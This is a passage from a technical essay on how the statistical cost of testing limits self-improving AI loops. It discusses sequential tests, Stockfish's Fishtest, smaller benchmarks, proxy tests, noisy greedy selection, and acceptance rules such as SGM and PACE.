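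In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) also began with short tests to reduce the "substantial cost" of running every new agent on the full benchmarks. Their system lets several agents learn from one another's records when they modify themselves. It reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for their version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, after producing about the same number of new agents. Better proposals can therefore reduce the testing needed for a given gain, although Lehmann and Vahdati's lineages show how much two runs of one method can differ.

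The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores were too noisy to confirm small improvements. An agent that passes 40% of 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, and one that passes half of 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points. The search could tolerate this noise because it kept every agent that could still edit code and used the scores to set each one's odds of being chosen as a parent. An agent scoring 50% receives a performance weight of 0.50, and one scoring 44% receives 0.35, before an adjustment that favours agents with fewer offspring. An unlucky test therefore makes a good agent less likely to have descendants but doesn't eliminate it. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

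The tests also became more expensive as the agents improved. Some of the improved agents attempted each task several times and chose the best solution, which uses more tokens. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that the better agents generally cost more to run than the original. This may partly explain why two simplified versions of the system, which found weaker agents, cost only about $10,000 each.

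The choice of model and tasks mattered even more. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, running 60 tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini cost about $5, one-seventieth of the price on SWE-bench. The search on Polyglot used at most 50 tasks, and scores on them rose from 14.0% for the original agent to 38.0% for the best one. On the full benchmark, they rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The original agent scored almost the same on both sets, so the best agent's extra 7 points on the smaller set probably came from selecting it on so few tasks.

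Papers on later systems in the same family give the size of a search in evaluations instead of rounds. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that an earlier method used 8,000 evaluations for one task, and limits one of its own experiments to 1,024 to control the cost.

### Autoresearch

Testing takes nearly all the time in autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. As VentureBeat describes it, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, typically trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and measures its error on text held out from training. The agent keeps the edit if the error falls and otherwise restores the old code. This is the greedy rule with a single training run as the test. One overnight session completed 126 experiments and reduced the error from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte of text. At five minutes each, the training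 runs alone would take ten and a half hours.

In a longer session, the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, and Fortune (2026) reports that they cut its training time by 11%. VentureBeat reports a drop from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours. If the changes contributed equally, each saved about 0.6%.

With gains this small, a single run can easily be misleading. *Who Moved the Frontier?* measured the noise in a version of autoresearch adapted for Apple computers. In 26 five-minute runs on a Mac mini, the standard deviation between random seeds was 0.038. If that version reports error in the same unit, the noise is larger than the whole gain from Karpathy's overnight session. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because the Mac mini had time for only 20 training steps with the original settings, and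 a faster chip completes many more.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the 20 accepted changes. If none of the 700 edits had any effect, and the agent compared each new result with the best so far, only about six edits would pass, because the first few lucky results would set a record that later ones could rarely beat. Some of the 20 may still be useless. The 11% saving on the larger model is evidence that the changes worked as a group, but it doesn't show which ones were responsible.

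Autoresearch could run 700 tests because each took only a few minutes on a small model and the results carried over to a larger one. Testing all 700 edits once on the larger model, at about two hours per run, would have taken around 1,400 hours, or two months of continuous running.

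## Can better test design avoid the cost?

A test with a fixed number of rollouts uses as many on an obviously bad candidate as on one that is almost level with the incumbent. Most better designs reduce the number of samples by some factor but don't change how fast that number grows as gains shrink. The exceptions are cases where a loop can prove an improvement or measure it with almost no noise.

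### Stopping once the evidence is clear

An ordinary significance test is unreliable when a loop tries to save rollouts by checking results as they arrive and stopping as soon as the candidate looks better. Each check is another chance for a useless candidate to pass by luck, and a loop that kept checking for long enough would eventually accept any such candidate. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), a guide to choosing the settings of AI models, treats this as the main obstacle to adaptive testing.

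E-values solve the problem by scoring evidence as winnings from a bet. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes a bettor who wagers against the null hypothesis, here that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair, so the bettor can't expect to make money. A bettor who starts with 1 unit then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, however often anyone checks the results. In general, as *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains, the test rejects the null hypothesis when the capital reaches 1/α.

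Suppose the candidate and the incumbent disagree on 10% of tasks. If they are equally good, each wins half of the disagreements. If the candidate is 1 point better, it wins 55% of them. The bettor stakes a tenth of the current capital on the candidate at every disagreement, so a win multiplies the capital by 1.1 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9. When the candidate really is 1 point better, the logarithm of the capital grows at each disagreement by an average of

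0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0050

Reaching 20 units requires total growth of ln 20, or about 3.0. That takes about 600 disagreements, or 6,000 tasks. For a 5-point gain, the candidate wins 75% of disagreements and the best stake is half the capital. The growth rate is 0.131 per disagreement, so the bettor needs about 23 disagreements, or 230 tasks. The 1-point gain takes about 26 times as many tasks as the 5-point gain, close to the factor of 25 expected from the inverse-square relation.

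*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) derives the general result, which is that the average length of such a test is approximately

(log *b*) / μ

where *b* is the capital required and μ is the average growth per observation. For small gains, μ is proportional to the square of the gain, so the inverse-square relation survives.

The right stake also depends on the size of the improvement. If the candidate were only 0.2 points better, it would win 51% of disagreements, and a bettor who staked a tenth of their money each time would usually lose money despite betting on the better system.

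The multipliers 1.1 and 0.9 are likelihood ratios. Each is the probability of the result if the candidate is 1 point better, divided by its probability if the two are equal. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) multiplies these ratios together and accepts the candidate if the product reaches an upper limit or rejects it if the product reaches a lower one. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that the betting test is equivalent to Wald's test without the lower limit. A self-improvement loop needs a lower limit because the test of a useless candidate could otherwise go on forever.

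In the same example, suppose we allow at most a 5% chance of accepting an equally good candidate and a 5% chance of missing a 1-point gain. A fixed-size test takes about 10,800 tasks. The SPRT takes an average of about 5,300 if the candidate is equal or 1 point better, and about 8,700 in the hardest case, when the true gain is half a point. It finishes sooner when the candidate is much better or much worse. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies betting-based tests to language models.

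A sequential test can take longer than a fixed one, though. If each rollout takes 10 hours and the loop runs 500 tasks at once, 5,300 tasks take 11 batches, or more than four days. With enough machines, the fixed test could run all 10,800 tasks at once and finish in 10 hours. Sequential tests therefore suit short tasks better than long ones, unless compute is scarcer than time.

### A sequential test in practice

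The open-source chess engine Stockfish has one of the most developed testing systems of any self-contained program. People write most of the changes, and the testing system, Fishtest, uses volunteers' computers to play each proposed version against the current one and measures the difference in strength in Elo points. Between two nearly equal engines, a gain of 1 Elo raises the expected score per game from 50% to about 50.14%, counting a draw as half a win.

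Fishtest uses a version of the SPRT with a 5% chance of each kind of error. It first tests a candidate in short games, with 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move for each side. If the candidate passes, Fishtest runs games six times as long. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the system analyses games in pairs, which saves a substantial number of games, and sets its limits in "normalized Elo". This unit divides a gain by the noise in the results, so the expected length of a test doesn't depend on how often games are drawn.

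The test on short games has limits of 0 and 2 normalized Elo, and 2 normalized Elo is about 1 ordinary Elo at recent draw rates. The standard SPRT formulas then give these average lengths:

| True gain | Sequential test | Fixed test with the same error rates |
|---|---|---|
| −1 Elo | 59,000 games | 327,000 games |
| 0 | 160,000 | 327,000 |
| 0.5 Elo | 262,000 | 327,000 |
| 1 Elo | 160,000 | 327,000 |
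| 2 Elo | 59,000 | 327,000 |
| 6 Elo | 16,000 | 327,000 |

Recent tests were about this long, judging by results for accepted changes reprinted on the website Next Chess Move. A change to the engine's search in *Dev Builds » 20260710-1819* (2026) passed after 85,504 short games and 205,800 long ones. Its winning margins imply gains of about 1.6 Elo in the short games and 1.1 in the long ones. Another, in *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026), passed after 89,472 short games and 95,880 long ones, with implied gains of about 1.5 and 1.6 Elo. A much larger improvement, of about 6 Elo, needed 14,992 games to pass the short-game test, according to *Dev Builds » 20251228-1359* (2025).

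These gains are probably overestimates. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* warns that the measured gains of changes that pass are biased upward, so their sum usually exceeds the total gain measured later. It also recommends stopping after four or five attempts at the same idea, because with more attempts a version becomes too likely to pass by luck.

Fishtest can run these tests because each game takes so little compute. The project estimates that a short game takes about half a minute on one processor core and a long game about three minutes, so testing the July change took about 11,000 core-hours. The Stockfish 16 release notes describe a system that could use tens of thousands of cores, and 10,000 of them could do that work in little more than an hour. Stockfish keeps improving. Version 19 came out in September 2026, seven months after version 18, and its developers report a gain of up to 44 Elo.

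But the cost still rises steeply as gains shrink. The FAQ says that the resources a test uses are proportional to

(game duration) / (normalized Elo)²

which combines the cost of longer tasks with the inverse-square relation. Stronger engines need stricter tests. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists limits of 0 and 10 Elo for most engines, 0 and 5 for the top 200, 0 and 3 for the top 30, and 0 and 2 for Stockfish's short games. Moving the limits from 10 points apart to 2 points apart multiplies the number of games by 25, if the noise stays the same. Sequential testing saves about half the games with either pair of limits.

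### Testing many candidates in stages

A loop with many candidates can give all of them a test that takes little compute, and give a test that takes more compute only to those that pass. The Darwin Gödel Machine did this with its sets of 10, 60 and 200 tasks, and Fishtest does it with short and long games.

On Fishtest, a change with no effect would use about 5,800 core-hours if it went straight to the long games. The short games use about 1,300 core-hours, and only 5% of such changes go on to the long games, so playing the short games first reduces the average to about 1,600. A change with no effect at either speed has only about a one in 1,700 chance of passing both tests, so the two stages also help prevent useless changes from being accepted by luck when there are hundreds of candidates.

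Hugging Face describes a similar method for comparing language models, called Flash-HELM. It runs a small part of a large test collection on every model, then runs the more precise and expensive evaluations only on the models that rank near the top.

The theory of bandits, named after slot machines, sets a limit on this kind of saving. The problem is to find the best of several options when each trial gives a noisy result. Let Δ<sub>i</sub> be the gap between the best candidate and candidate *i*. For a fixed chance of error and a given amount of noise, the number of samples needed by even the most efficient method grows in proportion to

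Σ 1/Δ<sub>i</sub>²

The sum runs over all the candidates except the best. Each term is the usual amount of testing needed to tell two systems apart, so elimination lets us stop testing weak candidates early, but close comparisons still need a lot of testing.

Suppose there are sixteen candidates, and the best leads one rival by 1 point, four by 5 points and ten by 10 points. Let one unit be the number of samples per candidate needed to resolve a 1-point gap. Testing all sixteen equally takes 16 units. With ideal elimination, the best candidate and its closest rival need 1 unit each, the four that trail by 5 points need 0.04 each, and the ten weakest need 0.01 each. The total is 2.26 units, about one-seventh of what equal testing takes. If every gap halves, both designs need four times as many samples, and this ratio stays the same.

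A self-improvement loop doesn't have to find the best candidate. If two are almost equally good, it can choose either and skip the comparison that would need the most samples. It still has to check that its choice beats the incumbent, and the number of samples this check needs is proportional to the inverse square of the gain.

### Smaller benchmarks

Many benchmark items tell an evaluator little about which model is better. Almost every model may pass some items and fail others, and groups of items may always give the same result. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, offers a way to choose the useful ones. A common version gives each system an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones:

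chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>)

The evaluator estimates these numbers from many earlier models' results. The tinyBenchmarks method then groups items with similar statistical profiles and keeps one representative of each group. Hugging Face reports that this method reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. On HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, a different method cut computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models.

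Those savings depend on the models' scores being far apart. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, compared several ways of shrinking benchmarks, using published results for hundreds of models. They measured how far apart two models' full-benchmark scores had to be for each reduced benchmark to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time.

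With only 10 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, no method of choosing the questions could reliably rank two models less than 3.5 points apart. For pairs 2 points apart, no method was right more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 500 questions, several methods ranked such pairs correctly more than 90% of the time, but so did choosing questions at random. On the larger benchmarks, random choice became competitive at about 250 questions.

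A self-improvement loop mostly compares similar models, which are hard to rank. Yauney and colleagues examined 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, most of which scored between 27% and 40%. For 51% of the model pairs, a set of 25 questions was unlikely to preserve the ranking. Even with 1,000 questions, 21% of the pairs were too close for most methods to rank consistently.

Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time is also a weaker standard than the one in the usual power calculation. It requires a true difference of 0.84 standard errors instead of 2.8, so meeting the stricter standard takes about 11 times as many randomly chosen questions.

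The savings are much smaller for agents. Hugging Face describes a method that keeps only tasks that earlier agents passed between 30% and 70% of the time, which cuts the number of tasks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the agents' ranking. Each task is a long rollout with its own noise, so a few representative tasks can't replace the rest as easily as a few multiple-choice questions can. Hugging Face found no general method that reduces the cost of benchmarks in which the agent trains models.

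In item response theory, when an edit slightly raises an agent's ability, the information one attempt at a task gives about the change is proportional to *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *a* is the task's discrimination (how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability) and *p* is the chance of passing. With equal discrimination, a task at 50% gives 2.8 times as much information as one at 90%, and 25 times as much as one at 99%. A loop may therefore need far fewer attempts if it drops tasks its agent almost always passes. Once all the tasks are near 50%, choosing them by difficulty can't reduce the number of attempts any further.

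Dropping the hardest tasks is riskier. An edit might let the agent solve a type of task that every earlier version failed, but a benchmark chosen from those versions' results might leave out every task of that type. The loop would have to reselect tasks as the agent changed, which means running the full benchmark from time to time.

### Less noisy scores

Pass-or-fail scoring discards information, because an agent that nearly solves a task gets the same zero as one that never starts. Suppose the quality of an agent's work follows a bell curve, and a proposed change to the agent shifts the whole curve up slightly. If half of the attempts pass, a test that counts passes needs about 1.6 times as many samples to detect the improvement as one that measures quality directly. If only 5% pass, it needs 4.5 times as many, and if only 1% pass, 14 times. Partial credit is therefore most valuable on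 tasks that are still hard for the agent.

METR considers a version of its time horizon that uses continuous scores and measures how long a human would need to match the agent's score. METR calls this "much more statistically efficient" than the pass-or-fail version, but it requires human scores at many working times instead of one. Some tasks also have no meaningful partial score. A proof with a gap may be worthless, and an agent that earns more partial credit may be no closer to finishing the job.

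For language models, the loss on a known correct answer is a continuous score. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested how much this score helps. They defined a benchmark's signal as the difference between the best and worst models' scores, and its noise as the variation in scores among the last few saved versions of one training run, each divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation in how often results from small models correctly predicted which of two training datasets would be better for a larger model.

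The researchers then replaced accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, adjusted for its length. The effect was largest on mathematics and programming, where small models rarely produce a complete correct answer:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Bits per byte | Correct predictions, usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
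| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Average score on all 30 benchmarks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The predictions compare models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, and guessing would be right half the time. On MBPP, the ratio rose by a factor of 21. Matching that gain by averaging independent repeats would take more than 400 repeats.

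Choosing better items can also help, even if it makes the benchmark smaller. A set of 16 subjects from MMLU had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the whole test, and predictions based on it were right 2.6 percentage points more often. Faulty questions may partly explain this, since half of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contained errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

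Bits per byte is a limited measure of agents because it requires a correct answer written in advance, and an agent can complete a task in many ways, most of which nobody has written down. It also measures the probability the model assigns to that answer, not whether the model would produce it. On a few benchmarks, switching to bits per byte made predictions worse. When small models were used to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's score on SQuAD, a reading test, the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

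### Replacing the expensive test with a cheap one

Small training runs and short tasks are proxies for a test that costs too much. A proxy can cut the cost per sample by a factor of hundreds, far more than a sequential test can save. It also introduces a bias, because a change may help more on the proxy than on the real task, or less, or may do harm. The typical error of a test then has two parts:

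error² = bias² + variance / *n*

More samples reduce only the second part. If a loop's budget covers 200 long rollouts of each version, and the versions are tested on separate tasks at 50% accuracy, the measured gain has a standard error of 5 points. If short rollouts cost a hundredth as much, the same budget covers 20,000 of each version, and the standard error falls to 0.5 points. But if gains on short and long tasks typically differ by 2 points, the short test's total error is about 2.1 points. The short test is then better for finding a 5-point gain, but it can't confirm a 1-point gain at any sample size. With more than about six times the budget, the long test would be more accurate.

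Proxies are therefore most useful early, when gains are large and budgets are small. As gains shrink, the proxy's bias must shrink too. Otherwise, additional samples reduce the statistical uncertainty around an estimate that may be wrong.

How well a proxy works depends on the benchmark as well as the model's size. *Signal and Noise* tested whether results from models with 60 million parameters could predict which of two training datasets would be better for models with 1 billion. Measured in bits per byte, the small models' scores identified the better dataset 94.5% of the time on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, but only 63.7% of the time on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Averaging the scores of several saved versions of each model slightly improved most predictions and required almost no extra training.

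In one case from chess, the proxy favored the wrong version. A change in *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) made Stockfish slower, and it failed a test of short games, losing by about 0.6 Elo after 376,800 games. When Fishtest limited each side by the number of positions it examined instead of by time, the changed version won by about 3.6 Elo. It also passed a test with very long games, and the developers accepted it. An automatic rule that required every change to pass the short games would have rejected it, and playing more short games would not have corrected the mistake.

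Even a good proxy can misstate the size of a gain. Stockfish's *Useful data* estimates that making the engine 1% faster is worth 2.10 Elo in short games but only 1.43 in long ones. Fishtest handles such differences by requiring changes to pass tests in both. It saves money by rejecting some changes after the short games, then uses the long games to decide which of the rest to keep.

A model could also predict the result of a test without running it. Prediction-powered inference uses a model to predict the results of many tasks, runs a small random sample of them, and uses the sample to correct the average prediction. Without this correction, any systematic error in the predictions would bias the estimate. With unlimited predictions, the number of real rollouts needed for the same precision falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results. A correlation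 of 0.5 reduces the number of rollouts by 25%, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it by 64%.

To help compare two versions, the model has to predict which tasks the candidate will newly pass or fail. Predicting that some tasks are hard for both versions doesn't help, because a paired test already removes that variation. Predicting the changes is likely to be hardest for small edits, where most of the disagreements between versions come from chance.

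### Improvements that need few samples

Sequential tests, staged elimination, better items and continuous scores can be combined, although their savings overlap. If together they made testing a hundred times cheaper, a loop with the same budget could detect gains one-tenth as large. In the example at the beginning, the typical gain halves and the cost of a rollout doubles over some period, so verifying the same amount of progress becomes sixteen times as expensive. A hundredfold saving would offset less than two of those periods. The saving is available only once, but it might be enough if ideas run out first or the budget grows quickly.

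A proof has no sampling error. If a loop can prove that new code always produces the same output as the old code with fewer operations, it needs no rollouts, however small the saving. The work needed to find the proof depends on the code rather than on the size of the saving.

When a change doesn't affect a program's behaviour, a speedup is almost as easy to confirm. Stockfish has a built-in benchmark that searches from a fixed set of positions and counts every position the engine examines. If this count stays the same, the change probably hasn't altered how the engine plays. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* gives an example where five runs of about 4.3 seconds each measured the running time to within about 0.1%. The error from random variation in timing still shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, but it is so small that a few runs can confirm a 1% improvement.

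Direct timing takes far less computation than playing games. In *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301* (2026), a change that fetches data from memory slightly earlier passed after 480,448 short games, or about 4,000 core-hours, with a measured gain of about 0.7 Elo. Direct timing found the same improvement in a few runs. The change reduced running time by about 1.0% on one type of processor and 0.5% on another, but made almost no difference on a third. The developers ask for timings on several machines because even precise measurements on one can't show what will happen on the others.

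A self-improvement loop could test many efficiency improvements this way, including faster code for training or running models. It would have to check that the output stays the same, because even a change in how a program rounds numbers can affect what a model learns, as probably happened in the nanoGPT contest. Changes meant to improve an agent's decisions rarely allow such a check, so the loop still has to test them on a sample of tasks.

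## Does each improvement have to be detected?

A self-improvement loop can make progress even if no one can tell which of its changes helped. If a weak test selects the better version slightly more often than the worse one, the gains can outweigh the mistakes over hundreds of repetitions. Evidence far too weak for statistical significance might then be enough to keep a system improving, and the usual power calculations would overstate how much testing self-improvement requires. Whether this works depends mainly on how much harm the average proposed change does.

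### What a noisy test is worth

Suppose the true effects of a loop's proposed changes follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, in percentage points. A test measures each effect with an error of mean zero and standard deviation σ. The measured effects then follow a wider bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation ω, where ω² = τ² + σ².

The greedy rule keeps a change if its measured effect is above zero. That happens with probability Φ(μ/ω), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below *z*. Keeping the same share of changes at random would gain μΦ(μ/ω) per test. The greedy rule does better because large measured effects tend to come from large true ones. On average, a change that measures 1 point above μ is truly τ²/ω² points above it. Over all the measurements above zero, this advantage adds up to (τ²/ω)φ(μ/ω), where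 φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. The expected gain per test is therefore

μΦ(μ/ω) + (τ²/ω)φ(μ/ω)

The three cases below all have τ = 1. The third column gives the size of a paired test with that much noise if the two versions disagree on 10% of tasks.

| Average effect μ | Noise σ | Tasks per test | Expected gain per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 points | 110 | +0.13 points |
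| −1 point | 3 points | 110 | −0.26 points |
| −1 point | 0.5 points | 4,000 | +0.05 points |

In the first case, the test has only about a 5% chance of finding a true 1-point gain significant, and about 40% of the changes the loop keeps are harmful. The loop still gains 0.13 points per test, roughly a third of the 0.40 it would gain with a perfect test. If it kept only significant improvements, it would gain about 0.02 points per test from the same measurements.

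Internet companies face the same decision when they run A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, prove that a firm should adopt a change whenever its expected true effect, given the measurement, is positive. With bell curves, this means adopting it when the measured effect exceeds

−μσ²/τ²

If the average change is neutral, this threshold is zero and the greedy rule is the best one, no matter how noisy the test is. A significance test then rejects too many changes. Tripuraneni, Madeka and colleagues (2021) similarly found that the usual 5% significance rule was "far from optimal" for deciding on changes to Amazon's supply chain.

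### When the average change does harm

The second case in the table has the same noise as the first, but the average change lowers the score by a point. The greedy rule still keeps 38% of the changes, and most of those are harmful. Raising the threshold stops the losses, but even at the best threshold, 9 points, so few changes qualify that the expected gain is less than a ten-thousandth of a point per test.

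A small average harm is enough to cancel the benefit of selection. With a spread of 1 point and noise of 3 points, the greedy rule stops gaining once the average change lowers the score by about 0.27 points. If the average change lowers it by a full point, the noise has to stay below about 0.88 points for the greedy rule to gain anything. Keeping the noise that low takes about 1,300 tasks per test at 10% disagreement, compared with the 7,800 needed to detect a 1-point gain with 80% power.

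The inverse-square relation also holds here. If all the effects shrink by half, so that the average change lowers the score by half a point and the spread is half a point, the noise also has to fall by half, and each test needs about 5,200 tasks just to break even. A loop whose proposals are mostly harmful can use smaller tests than the usual power calculation requires, but each halving of its gains still quadruples the number of tasks a test needs.

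The average effect depends on the system and the proposer. There are more ways to worsen a well-tuned program than to improve it, and in Karpathy's longer autoresearch session only 20 of about 700 edits helped. A better proposer can raise the average by discarding bad ideas before any test. If the average effect is positive, the loop can keep every change without testing it and gain an average of μ per change. This may be why the agent in *The RSI Tax* that only kept notes did about as well as the loops that tested their changes.

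### Many cheap tests or a few precise ones

When the average change is neutral and the noise is much larger than the spread of true effects, the formula simplifies to

expected gain per test ≈ 0.4 × τ²/σ

Using four times as many tasks in a test halves the noise but only doubles the expected gain. A fixed budget of tasks therefore produces a larger total gain when it is split into many small tests than into a few large ones. Suppose the budget is 7,800 tasks, the spread is 1 point and the versions disagree on 10% of tasks. One test of 7,800 tasks has an expected gain of about 0.38 points. Splitting the budget into 78 tests of 100 tasks raises the total expected gain to about 9.4 points, although there will be no way to tell which changes were responsible.

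Selecting on weak evidence makes testing much cheaper. It also slows, but doesn't stop, the growth in cost as improvements get smaller. When a loop confirms every step, dividing the same total gain into *k* steps multiplies the samples needed by *k*³. With small tests of a fixed size, halving the spread of effects cuts the expected gain per test to a quarter, so the same progress takes four times as many tests, and the samples needed grow with *k*² instead. In the example from the first section, where the typical gain halves and the cost of a rollout doubles, the cost of the same progress rises eightfold instead of sixteenfold.

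The calculation assumes that 78 new candidates are readily available for the 78 small tests. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) warns that average quality may fall as a company tests more ideas. If the additional ideas are harmful on average, the small tests may lose points. The paper also says that one benefit of running more experiments is that their results help the company estimate how good its ideas usually are. A loop would need such an estimate to set its threshold.

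Making candidates also takes time. In an image-classification experiment by Wu and colleagues, training the initial model and six candidates took 4.1 hours on one chip. Two confirmation tests, each comparing a candidate with the incumbent on 25,000 images, took about a minute in total. When a test takes so little time compared with training a candidate, it makes sense to test precisely. The first test confirmed a gain of 11.9 points. The second rejected a candidate that had led by 0.4 points in development but showed no gain on the confirmation images.

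The errors also have to be independent from one round to the next, which they aren't if the loop keeps reusing the same tasks.

### When a few changes bring most of the gain

Very large effects are extremely rare under a bell curve, but in some fields a few ideas bring most of the progress. Suppose that, out of 100 proposed changes, two would each add 5 points, ten would each add half a point, and the rest would do nothing. At 10% disagreement, a test with 80% power to detect a 5-point gain needs about 310 tasks. Testing all 100 changes this way takes 31,000 tasks and finds about 8 points of improvement. A test with the same power to detect a half-point gain needs 31,400 tasks, so testing all 100 changes takes 3.1 million tasks, about a hundred times as many, and finds about 14 points.

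Azevedo and colleagues work out when it is better to look only for large effects. They assume that the average idea does harm and that the chance of an effect larger than *x* falls roughly as *x*<sup>−γ</sup>. A small γ means the distribution has a fat tail, so very large effects are relatively common.

Their informal argument considers a firm that adopts only ideas measuring several standard errors above zero. With *n* users per test, the standard error is proportional to 1/√*n*, so the smallest effect the firm can reliably find is too. Adding up the value of all the effects above that size gives

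value of one test ∝ *n*<sup>(γ − 1)/2</sup>

If γ is below 3, the exponent is below 1, so halving the size of each test loses less than half of its value. Running twice as many tests of half the size then brings a larger total gain. If γ is above 3, halving the size loses more than half of the value, so a few large tests are better. The result applies when tests are small. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), the published version of the paper, calls the two approaches "lean" and "big".

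The team estimated γ from about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, with an average of 19 million users each. The main measure was the proportion of searches in which users found what they wanted. Most changes had tiny effects, and the estimated average was slightly negative, so adopting every idea would have made the search engine worse. But the largest measured improvement was 1.5%, about 50 times the typical standard error, so a test with a hundredth of the users would probably have found it.

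The estimated γ for this measure was 1.15. By the formula, a test one-tenth the size would keep about 84% of the value, so ten small tests would yield more than eight times as much as one large test. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that running 20% more experiments, each with fewer users, would raise the expected gain by 18.5%. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter article, quotes the researchers' finding that the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains. A later overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), reports fat tails at Facebook and eBay as well.

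But the best test size depended on what Bing was measuring. For two measures of how much people used Bing in the long run, the estimated γ was about 4, which favours large tests. Azevedo and colleagues also caution against applying the Bing results to other products.

For AI, the nanoGPT speedrun offers some evidence that progress is uneven. If every halving of the training time counts equally, the second through 20th records account for more than three-quarters of the total speedup, and later records brought only small gains. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* describes a similar pattern as industry wisdom, with many big wins in products that have not yet been optimised and mostly small effects in those that have. A loop needs much less evaluation if it looks only for large improvements, but it may run out of them.

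### AlphaGo Zero's gate

An early self-improving system tested each new version of itself, a step its successor dropped. AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind described in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. A neural network chose the moves, and training on the resulting games improved the network. At regular intervals, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far. If the latest network won more than 55% of them, it took over generating the training games.

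With 400 games, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so an equally good network would pass only about 2% of the time. One that would win 52% of games in the long run would pass about 10% of the time. But training continued from the latest network even when it failed the test, so small gains could accumulate until a later version passed.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced later that year, had no such test. It updated a single network continually and always used the latest version to generate games. It won about 60% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero, although the two systems differed in other ways.

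Judging by the formula, this could work because a loop can improve without a gate if its changes help on average. Training adjusts a network in a direction that is better according to the data, so the average update probably helps. There is no similar reason to expect this of the edits a language model writes to its own instructions or code.

### Acceptance rules for language-model agents

Researchers have compared the greedy rule with stricter ones in several self-improvement loops. The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), by Wu and colleagues, limits the chance that a run will ever accept a change that doesn't help. It divides a total error allowance among the tests, giving each test a smaller share than the one before. With an allowance of 5%, the first test can have a false-positive rate of up to 2.5%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.05%.

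Wu and colleagues tried this on a program that estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals. Each run made up to 40 attempts to find a better number of intervals. One version of the loop accepted any change that looked better on eight tasks. SGM used the same eight tasks as a first screen, then tested the promising changes on up to 1,024 more. These are the averages over 2,000 runs:

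| Rule | Runs with at least one bad acceptance | Final success rate | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| Eight-task screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| SGM | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The eight-task screen achieved 94% of SGM's improvement with about a ninth of the evaluations. When the researchers required more accurate answers from the program, both rules reached the same success rate, but SGM used about three times as many evaluations. The program had only seven settings to choose from, and some were much better than others, so a weak test could do well.

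In a simulation with smaller effects, SGM's caution reduced progress. It ended with lower performance than a separate 5% test for each candidate in all four versions, and used more evaluations. It made fewer mistakes, but almost all the mistakes it avoided were changes with no effect, which would not have lowered performance.

A second rule, PACE, limits the error for each candidate instead of for the whole run. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested it on small Qwen models with instructions rewritten by another language model. The rule uses an e-value, the betting score from the previous section, and ignores questions on which both versions get the same result. Each win multiplies the candidate's score by 1.5 and each loss multiplies it by 0.5. The loop accepts the candidate when the score reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins.

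The score tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. If the versions disagree on 10% of questions, this requires a true gain of about 2.6 points. If the gain is smaller, the score tends to shrink, so adding questions usually doesn't help. PACE is designed to find large improvements and will miss most small ones.

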